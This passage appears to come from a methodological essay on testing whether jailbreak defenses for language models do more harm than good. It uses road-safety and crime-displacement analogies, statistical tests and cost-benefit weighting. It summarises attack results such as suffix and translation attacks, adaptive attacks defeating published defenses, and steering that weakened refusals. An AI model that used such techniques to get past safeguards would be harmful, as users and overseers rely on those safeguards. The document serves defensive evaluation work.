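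Fifteen of the 22 harmful results came from dissertations and government reports that had never appeared in a journal. A reader who relied on journals would have missed most of them, as cardiologists missed the lorcainide trial for 13 years. The literature on jailbreak defenses may have a similar gap, because many papers present the researchers' own new method, and researchers would rarely write a paper about one that made models less safe.

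### Safer cars and riskier driving

A treatment can also do harm by making people feel safer, so that they take more risks. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) list everyday examples, such as driving faster in a well-protected car or leaving the childproof cap off a medicine bottle. Economists call this offsetting or compensating behavior.

The best-known study is *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), by the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, collapsible steering columns and other safety features. The study found evidence that drivers took more risks afterwards. According to Robertson's (1977) *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the car had cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

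A made-up example shows how much riskier driving would have to become for this to happen. Suppose 1,000 crashes kill 100 people inside the cars and 20 outside them, and a new safety feature cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 40%.

| | Crashes | Deaths inside | Deaths outside | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety feature | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Feature, same driving | 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
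| Partial offset | 1,200 | 72 | 24 | 96 |
| Full offset | 1,500 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Reversal | 1,700 | 102 | 34 | 136 |

If crashes rise by 20%, the feature still saves more than half of the lives it would have saved if people had driven as before. A 50% rise cancels the benefit, and only a larger rise makes the feature harmful overall. Riskier driving can therefore remove only part of the benefit, but many people who cite Peltzman treat any sign of it as proof that the rules were useless.

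The table also shows where to look for riskier driving. If drivers who wear seat belts become careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise, because a driver's belt doesn't protect them.

In 1982, the psychologist Gerald Wilde published a theory that went further than Peltzman's. He called it risk homeostasis, and it holds that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior to stay near it. A safer car would then save no lives in the long run unless people also came to want less risk. For Peltzman, the offset can be of any size, because it depends on what drivers gain and lose by taking more risk. In Wilde's theory the offset must be complete, which makes the theory easier to test.

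#### The evidence against full offset

Peltzman had to infer the effect of the rules from national trends, which also reflect changes in incomes, roads and the number of motorcycles. Other researchers reached different conclusions. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving but a much larger benefit from the safety features. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset.

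Seat belt laws later provided a better test, because US states introduced them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared changes in belt use and road deaths across states between 1983 and 1997. The laws lowered deaths among people in vehicles by about 4% to 6%. Belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, but the study found no significant evidence of riskier driving in deaths among people outside vehicles.

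*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson et al., 2023) reproduced this result and added 22 years of data. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt lowered occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. This is hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory, since drivers had decades to return to their target level of risk and evidently didn't.

Some evidence favors a larger offset. Winston and colleagues found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. Antilock brakes may encourage this more than seat belts do, because drivers can feel the difference when they brake. The size of the offset probably varies by safety feature. None of these studies gives good reason to think that a safety feature has increased total deaths.

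### Crime that moves elsewhere

If the police watch one street closely, burglars may move to the next one. Criminologists call this displacement, and many of them long expected it to undo most of the benefit of locks, cameras and patrols. But burglars may also stay away from the whole neighborhood, perhaps because they don't know where the extra patrols end. Nearby streets then become safer too, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

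Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. These contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved to another place, time, target or method. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell beyond the measure's target, in 27%. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the gains in the protected area with the changes nearby. Where crime had moved, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the measures still tended to reduce crime overall.

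Bowers and Johnson (2003) devised the weighted displacement quotient for comparisons of this kind. It uses crime counts from three areas before and after the measure begins: the protected area (A), the surrounding area (B) and a control area (C) far enough away to be unaffected.

quotient = (B after ÷ C after − B before ÷ C before) ÷ (A after ÷ C after − A before ÷ C before)

Dividing by the count for the control area removes changes that would have happened anyway. The quotient makes sense only if the protected area improved compared with the control area. A positive result means the surrounding area benefited too. A result between 0 and −1 means displacement offset some of the gain, and a result below −1 means displacement did more harm than the measure did good.

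In the following invented example, a town adds street patrols.

| Burglaries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area (A) | 200 | 120 |
| Surrounding area (B) | 100 | 90 |
| Control area (C) | 1,000 | 800 |

The surrounding area's ratio to the control area rises from 0.10 to 0.1125, a change of +0.0125. The protected area's ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.15, a change of −0.05. The quotient is 0.0125 ÷ −0.05 = −0.25, so the increase in the surrounding area offset a quarter of the gain in the protected area.

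Burglaries fell by 20% in the control area, so without the patrols we would expect 160 in the protected area and 80 in the surrounding one. The patrols prevented 40 burglaries in the protected area, but apparently moved 10 of them to the surrounding area. A town that looked only at the raw counts would have concluded that both areas had benefited, because burglaries in the surrounding area also fell, from 100 to 90.

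The quotient depends heavily on which areas researchers choose. If burglars move beyond the surrounding area, the researchers won't see the displacement, and if they move into the control area, the protected area will look better than it should. The quotient also doesn't measure whether burglars switch to other crimes, such as fraud.

#### A displacement quotient for defenses

The same idea works for a defense if the attack it was built to stop is treated as the protected area and other kinds of request as the surroundings. Researchers don't need a control area, because they can run the undefended model on the same requests. As with the net change, they must weight each change by the share of traffic it applies to.

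On Vicuna, measured by refusal phrases, retokenization lowered the success rate of the suffix attack by 58 percentage points and raised the rate for plain requests by 22. If half of all harmful requests carry the suffix, the quotient is (22 × 0.5) ÷ (−58 × 0.5) = −0.38, so about 62% of the gain remains. If one in ten carries it, the quotient is (22 × 0.9) ÷ (−58 × 0.1) = −3.4, so the harm is more than three times the gain. The harm and the gain are equal, and the quotient is −1, when 27.5% of harmful requests carry the suffix.

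### How far the comparison with language models goes

When a defense backfires, the result resembles a drug's side effect, because the defense itself is the cause and only the model's behavior has changed. Researchers can send the same request to the defended and the undefended model thousands of times with no risk to a patient, whereas doctors can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment.

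The comparison with drivers doesn't work for the model. Retokenization didn't make Vicuna feel protected, and nothing suggests that Vicuna tries to return to a target number of harmful answers. Explanations of Cambridge-Somerville that depend on disappointment or on bragging to friends don't apply either. A fixed model without memory also starts each new conversation in the same state, so it has no equivalent of harm that builds up over 30 years.

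Only people can compensate in Peltzman's sense. Attackers can look for a new method, users can ask for riskier things or trust the answers too much, and developers can relax other precautions. Displacement can refer to a change in either the model's responses or the attacker's requests. If a model becomes less safe in Swahili after training in English, it responds differently to the same requests. An attacker who switches to Swahili is changing the requests, much as a burglar moves to a different street.

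There is good evidence that attackers adapt, as some did towards the end of Anthropic's public demonstration. Adaptation only partly offsets the benefit of a safeguard, because it takes extra effort and some attackers will give up.

There is very little direct evidence for users and developers. Most tests of defenses use a fixed list of requests, so they can't show whether people would have asked for different things if they had known about a filter. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers randomly told some developers that a filter was in place and then measured how carefully they tested their model. The closest evidence is reports of security workers who moved to open models after too many refusals, but they were avoiding a restriction, not taking more risks because they felt protected by it.

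We can still calculate how far a developer could neglect safety training before losing the benefit of a filter. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests and a filter stops 90% of those answers, which leaves 0.2%. The benefit would disappear if the developer relied on the filter and let the model's own rate rise to 20%. If the filter stops only 30%, a rise from 2% to about 2.9% is enough. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous with a weak filter, especially if the developer has seen only its results against old attacks. A developer who had tested McKenzie and colleagues' layered filters only against the attack they stopped completely would probably have overestimated how well they worked.

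## How to test a defense for net benefit

A test should show whether a defense makes harmful answers rarer overall, and whether that gain justifies the harmless requests it blocks. The table lists the steps in order. Several are standard in medicine, and those marked "proposal" have no established counterpart in tests of jailbreak defenses.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Compare the same requests with and without the defense | Established |
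| Add a third version with a neutral change of similar size | Proposal, modeled on the placebo |
| Test defenses singly and together | Recommended, often skipped |
| Include plain requests, attacks, harmless look-alikes, other languages and agents | Each is established, but few studies include them all |
| Check the judge separately on each version's answers | Recommended, rarely done |
| Count the requests whose outcome changed, in a large enough sample | Standard in medicine, less common here |
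| Weigh harmful answers against false refusals | Standard in medicine, a proposal here |
| Set rules for release and withdrawal in advance | Mostly a proposal |

### Three versions of the same model

Comparing a model with and without the defense, at the same randomness settings, shows whether the defense made it less safe, but not why. A safety reminder, for example, might do harm because of its wording or because any extra text distracts the model.

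A third version can help separate these explanations. It contains a change about as large as the defense but with no safety purpose.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Steering Externalities* that such a change can matter a great deal. They wanted models to answer in JSON, a common format for structured data, so they used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state while it writes. To find the numbers, they averaged the difference in the model's internal states across 400 pairs of requests, such as "List 3 fruits" with and without the words "in JSON format".

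On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. It also raised the number of harmful answers to 400 plain HarmBench requests from zero to 46 (11.5%). Under an automated attack that combines several persuasion techniques, the share of harmful answers rose from 77% to 88.75%. Two other attacks each produced only two or three more harmful answers in 50 requests.

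Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the first few words of an answer more than the rest, and those words are where a model normally starts to refuse. For example, a model can't begin with "I'm sorry" if its answer has to start with a JSON bracket. They also cite earlier work in which steering in random directions weakened a model's safety.

The experiment covered only three small models from 2023 and 2024, and the automated judge may have scored some answers wrongly because of their unusual format. Steering also intervenes more directly than a prompt, so a prompt asking for JSON may have no such effect. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that only the safety content of a defense affects safety.

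The right neutral change depends on the defense. For a system prompt, it could be text about spelling and layout, with the same length and position. For further training, it could be the same number of steps on harmless examples. For a filter, the best comparison is probably one that blocks the same share of requests at random, because randomly blocking 10% of requests would also prevent about 10% of harmful answers. Developers should try several neutral prompts, since any one of them could have an unusual effect.

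Suppose a developer tests a safety reminder on 1,000 plain harmful requests and gets these results.

| Version | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No defense | 20 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 38 |
| Safety reminder | 36 |

The reminder did about as much harm as the neutral text, so rewording it probably wouldn't help, but shortening or moving it might. If the neutral text had led to 20 harmful answers, the wording would be the more likely cause. Either way, the developer should decide whether to use the reminder by comparing the 36 harmful answers with it to the 20 without it, since the neutral text only helps to explain the difference.

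#### Several defenses at once

Most services combine several defenses. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) that evaluators should test prompts, filters and other components separately and together, because one component can strengthen or cancel another. The paper reports no experiments, but Nawal and colleagues' four runs with a warning and a tool restriction show how such a test works.

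Neumann and Singh also point out that different companies often control different components. The company that trains a model may never see the system prompt an app developer adds, so the developer has to test the finished system.

Testing every combination of defenses quickly becomes impractical, since five defenses have 32 combinations. A reasonable shortcut is to test the model with no defenses, each one alone, all of them together, and all but one, leaving out each in turn. That takes 12 runs for five defenses. It can miss an interaction between two particular defenses, but it will show whether any one of them does harm alone or within the full set.

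### Choosing the requests

Each kind of request in the next table can reveal a problem that the others miss.

| Requests | A problem they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Retokenization made Vicuna answer more of them |
| Known jailbreaks | The self-check prompt did harm on Llama-3.1-70B only under the no-refusal prompt |
| Attacks by people who know the defense | Layered filters that stopped one strong attack let through 71% of attempts with another |
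| Harmless look-alikes | Models refused students who were defending computer systems |
| Several languages | The self-check prompt made Qwen2.5-7B safer in Swahili and less safe in English |
| Agent tasks | Self Eval prevented harmful final answers but not unsafe plans |

Attacks by people who know the defense are the most expensive part of testing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them over 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. A test of net benefit must also give the attackers the same time and number of tries to adapt to the undefended model. Otherwise, only the defended model faces attacks tailored to it, and the defense looks worse than it is.

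Testers should also read the requests before the test, because some lists contain questions that a model should answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. On such a list, a defense that reduced false refusals would appear to make the model easier to jailbreak.

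The developer should keep the test requests separate from those used to build the defense. In agent tests, the judge should score plans, stored notes and actions as well as the final answer.

### Scoring the answers

The choice of judge can matter more than the defense. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 AdvBench requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages that models know poorly. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 4 (2.7%) when another language model judged the content of the answers.

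As with retokenization, most of this gap probably comes from answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The content judge is much closer to the truth here, but nobody had checked its accuracy against human labels. A developer also can't rely on simply choosing the strictest judge. Nguyen and colleagues also used a trained classifier, which counted 94 successes for the translation attack and none for the nested-story attack, for which the content judge counted 56.

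#### Checking the judge

Recall is the share of harmful answers that a judge catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both on 596 human-labeled answers. A classifier built for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. Three general language models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

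*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports errors in the other direction. Across 6,442 human-labeled answers, automated judges greatly overstated how often attacks succeeded and were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different answers and judges, but they do mean that a judge's accuracy in one study doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in another.

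The judge's errors can differ between versions of the model, so to check the judge, the developer needs people to label a sample of answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend such checks and note that studies of jailbreaks rarely make them. They mention that Claude 2.1 gave a distinctive kind of safe answer that two judges often misclassified as harmful.

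With the results, the developer can correct the measured rate by rearranging the formula for judge errors given at the start:

true rate = (measured rate − share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of harmful answers caught − share of harmless answers wrongly flagged)

In the earlier example, the measured rates were 0.46 and 0.60. The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50 for one system and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50 for the other, so the apparent difference disappears.

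This correction is unreliable when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 18 harmful answers and 10 harmless ones, so over a third of its flags are wrong, and a small change in the 1% false positive rate would change the result a lot. But people can read all 28 flagged answers and check a random sample of the rest for harmful answers the judge missed.

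#### Equal numbers of attempts

Every version must get the same number of tries per request, because extra tries can raise the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random. For 83% of the requests, the judge flagged at least one answer as a success. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 their 50 requests at an ordinary setting. When they sent each request once, the model gave no harmful answers by any of their measures. When they sent each request 100 times, the content judge counted a success for half of the requests, while one of the researchers, who read the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%.

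More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, about 39.5% of requests will be counted as successful jailbreaks after 50 tries each, even if no answer is harmful. A judge that is accurate enough for single answers may therefore be useless for a test that scores each request by its worst answer.

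The most informative approach is to report the rate of harmful answers after one try and after, say, 10 and 100 tries. The first figure applies to an ordinary user, and the others apply to someone who keeps asking. A defense could improve the results for one kind of user and worsen them for the other.

### Counting the requests whose outcome changed

Because each version gets the same requests, the developer can see which requests got different results. In the hypothetical test of a safety reminder, 20 requests got a harmful answer without the reminder and 36 got one with it. The full results might look like this.

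| | Harmful with reminder | Not harmful with reminder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without reminder | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not harmful without reminder | 24 | 956 | 980 |
| Total | 36 | 964 | 1,000 |

The reminder led the model to answer 24 requests it had previously handled safely, and to safely handle 8 it had previously answered. The other 968 requests had the same outcome both times, so they don't indicate which version is safer.

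McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only the requests that changed. If the reminder had no effect, changes in each direction should be about equally common. The test measures how far the counts depart from that:

test statistic = (newly answered − newly refused)² ÷ (newly answered + newly refused)

Here, that is (24 − 8)² ÷ (24 + 8) = 256 ÷ 32 = 8. A value of at least 8 would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence that the reminder did harm. Treating the results as two unrelated groups of 1,000 would raise that chance to about 3% and make the evidence look much weaker.

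McNemar's test has several versions, and the one called "exact" is not the best. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes 161 cancer patients who had further treatment, of whom 16 gained a complete response and 6 lost one. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.033, which is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the exact test gives 0.053, which is not.

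Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test is too cautious and misses real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact result and gives 3.5% here. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined.

The size of the change matters as well as its statistical significance. The reminder raised the rate of harmful answers by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.7 points.

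The counts can also reveal harm that doesn't appear in the totals. If a defense leads to 30 new harmful answers and prevents 30 others, the rate stays the same and the test detects no difference, even though the new answers might all concern weapons and the prevented ones might all be rude jokes. Some changes will be random, since a model may answer the same request differently the next time. Running the undefended model twice shows how many changes to expect from randomness alone.

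Three versions of the model allow three possible comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026) argues in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that comparisons of more than two models should account for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. A simple way to do this is to choose one main comparison in advance, normally defense versus no defense on plain requests, and apply a stricter threshold to the rest. Different versions of one request, such as translations, also need to count as a group because their outcomes are likely to be related.

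### How many requests are enough

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two separate groups of requests and the usual 5% threshold, the approximate number needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harmful answers. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% threshold with the 80% power. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests for each version of the model. A rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800.

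Common benchmarks are much smaller. With HarmBench's 200 ordinary text requests, a test of this kind would detect a rise from 2% to 4% only about 22% of the time. With the 50 requests per attack that several studies used, the chance is below 10%. Finding no backfire in a study of this size is therefore very weak evidence against a small one.

Sending the same requests to each version can reduce the number needed:

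n = 7.84 × share of requests whose outcome changes ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If the defense only adds harmful answers, 2% of outcomes change and about 390 requests are enough. If 3% get worse and 1% get better, the test needs about 780. If outcomes under the two versions are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and the test again needs about 1,140. A developer who can't predict how many outcomes will change should plan for 1,140.

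### Weighing harmful answers against false refusals

A defense that prevents some harmful answers and turns away some harmless requests can't be judged by either number alone. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whom to examine further. Vickers and Elkin proposed a solution in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which expresses both kinds of error in one unit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula, which looks like this for refusals:

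net benefit = H × s − F × (1 − s) × w

H and F are again the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, and s is the share of all requests that are harmful. The weight w is how bad a false refusal is compared with a harmful answer.

In medicine, w comes from asking how likely a disease must be before a doctor would act. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, so w is 1/9 and missing a cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary biopsies. Similarly, a developer who wants the model to refuse any request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful uses a w of 1/99.

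#### A worked example

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A new defense raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on harmful requests and by 1 point on harmless ones. If every harmful request that the model doesn't refuse gets a harmful answer, the defense prevents 100 harmful answers. It also refuses 9,990 more of the 999,000 harmless requests.

On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same defense would stop 100 harmful answers and refuse 10 harmless requests. That result looks excellent only because half of the requests are harmful.

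*Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* (Piovani, Sokou and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in counts. The change in net benefit per million requests is 100 − 9,990 × w, measured in harmful answers prevented.

| One harmful answer is as bad as | w | Change in net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false refusals | 1/10 | −899 |
| 100 false refusals | 1/100 | about 0 |
| 1,000 false refusals | 1/1,000 | +90 |
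| 10,000 false refusals | 1/10,000 | +99 |

The defense is worthwhile if one harmful answer is worse than about 100 false refusals. Most people would probably put that number far above 100 for detailed help with a weapon and far below it for a rude joke. This is a good argument for strict filters on narrow, dangerous subjects and lenient ones elsewhere. A defense that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests (one with a higher d′) would do well over a wider range of these weights.

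If the judge has labeled harmful answers directly, the number of harmful answers the defense prevents is a better measure of its benefit than the rise in refusals, which misses cases where the model gives safe help instead of refusing.

#### Costs that fall on every request

Some defenses also make every answer slower or slightly worse. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* offers a version of net benefit for treatments that have a cost for everyone who receives them:

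net benefit = fall in the rate of bad outcomes − share treated × T

T is the harm of one treatment divided by the harm of one bad outcome. Suppose a developer paraphrases every message and this prevents 100 harmful answers per million requests. The share treated is 1, so the defense is worthwhile only if T is below 0.0001, meaning that 10,000 slower and less helpful replies do less harm in total than one harmful answer. If the developer paraphrases only the 1% of messages that a filter flags, and still prevents the same 100 harmful answers, then only 100 such replies must do less harm in total than one harmful answer.

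### Arbitrary weights, unknown traffic and high costs

One objection to this method is that nobody can say exactly how many false refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. *Decision curve analysis revisited* acknowledges that in medicine, too, this weight is usually subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. But a developer who skips the calculation still makes the choice. Anyone who releases the defense in the example has accepted 9,990 false refusals to prevent 100 harmful answers.

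People also don't have to agree on one weight. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of weights, and Vickers and colleagues advise using a method if it has the highest net benefit at every reasonable weight. In the example, people who think a harmful answer is as bad as 500 false refusals would make the same decision as those who say 50,000. The decision is open only if the range includes 100. In that case, the developer should publish the range and explain the choice.

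The share of harmful requests is also uncertain, and it affects the result as much as the weight does. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 1,000, the defense would turn away about 10 harmless requests for each harmful answer it stops, not 100. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* recommends adjusting net benefit when the average risk of the people in a study differs from that of the people who will use the method. Tests of defenses need the same adjustment, because harmful requests make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of real traffic.

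An operator can estimate the share of requests that are harmful by having people label a random sample. If 10 out of 10,000 are harmful, the true share is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%, so the defense rejects between 55 and 200 harmless requests for each harmful answer it stops. This range is wide but often enough for a decision. The same sample gives a rough estimate of the share of requests that contain jailbreaks, which the operator can compare with the defense's break-even share. Developers without access to traffic can report the break-even share and leave the comparison to the operator.

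Cost is a more serious objection for small developers. Testing three versions on 1,140 plain requests means generating 3,420 answers. If the judge flags 3% of them, people have to read about 100, plus a sample of the rest. Most companies can afford that, but it costs much more to test with attackers who adapt to the defense, speakers of several languages and realistic agent tasks.

Testing in stages would save money. Plain harmful requests and harmless look-alikes should come first, since they are cheap to test and represent most of the traffic that a defense is likely to affect. If the defense does more harm than good on these requests, and it wasn't built for a particularly dangerous attack, the developer can stop. Testing the neutral version can wait until there is harm to explain. Tests with attackers should come last, but a developer who skips them shouldn't claim that the defense resists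 attacks.

### Rules for release, monitoring and withdrawal

Xiong and colleagues recommend testing a model with and without steering before release, and again whenever the steering changes. This is sensible for any defense, and the test should also be repeated when the model changes, because the same reminder or self-check prompt has helped one model and harmed another.

The remaining rules are proposals. Before seeing any results, the developer should write down the range of weights and traffic shares, the main comparison, and the largest acceptable rise in harmful answers. The developer can deploy the defense if its net benefit is positive across the range and the whole 95% interval for the rise on plain requests is below that limit. With a limit of 1 point, the safety reminder would fail because its interval reaches 2.7 points.

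This rule is stricter than requiring no statistically significant rise, which a developer could satisfy by testing very few requests. It is still practical because, with 1,140 requests, the interval extends about 0.8 points either side of zero if 2% of outcomes change and the defense has no real effect.

Vickers and colleagues argue instead that people should normally choose the option with the best expected result, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, just as a person in a hurry should take the bus that has been faster on average. That makes sense when the options are otherwise equal. But a developer who tries 20 defenses and picks the one with the best score has probably picked one that scored well partly by luck, so it's worth running a fresh test of the winner.

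After release, the operator can send a random sample of real requests to an undefended copy of the model and compare its answers with the defended model's. Users don't see the copy's answers, so nobody gets a less safe answer because of the test, but the operator has to protect their privacy. The test can't show how the defense changes what people ask, so the operator also has to track the mix of requests, including languages and known jailbreaks. A fall in risky requests may only mean that users have moved to another model.

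Rules for withdrawing a defense should also account for false alarms from repeated testing. An operator who tests once a month at the 5% significance threshold has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A significant rise in harmful answers should therefore prompt an immediate second test on new requests. If the harm is severe, such as detailed help with a weapon, switching the defense off during the second test is safer, as long as the previous version is ready to replace it.

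If the second test confirms the rise and net benefit is negative for every weight in the agreed range, the operator should withdraw the defense or restrict it to the requests where it helps. If net benefit is negative for only some of the weights, someone who did not help build the defense should decide. The worst response would be to stop testing and keep the defense, as Californian authorities did with their prison visit program.
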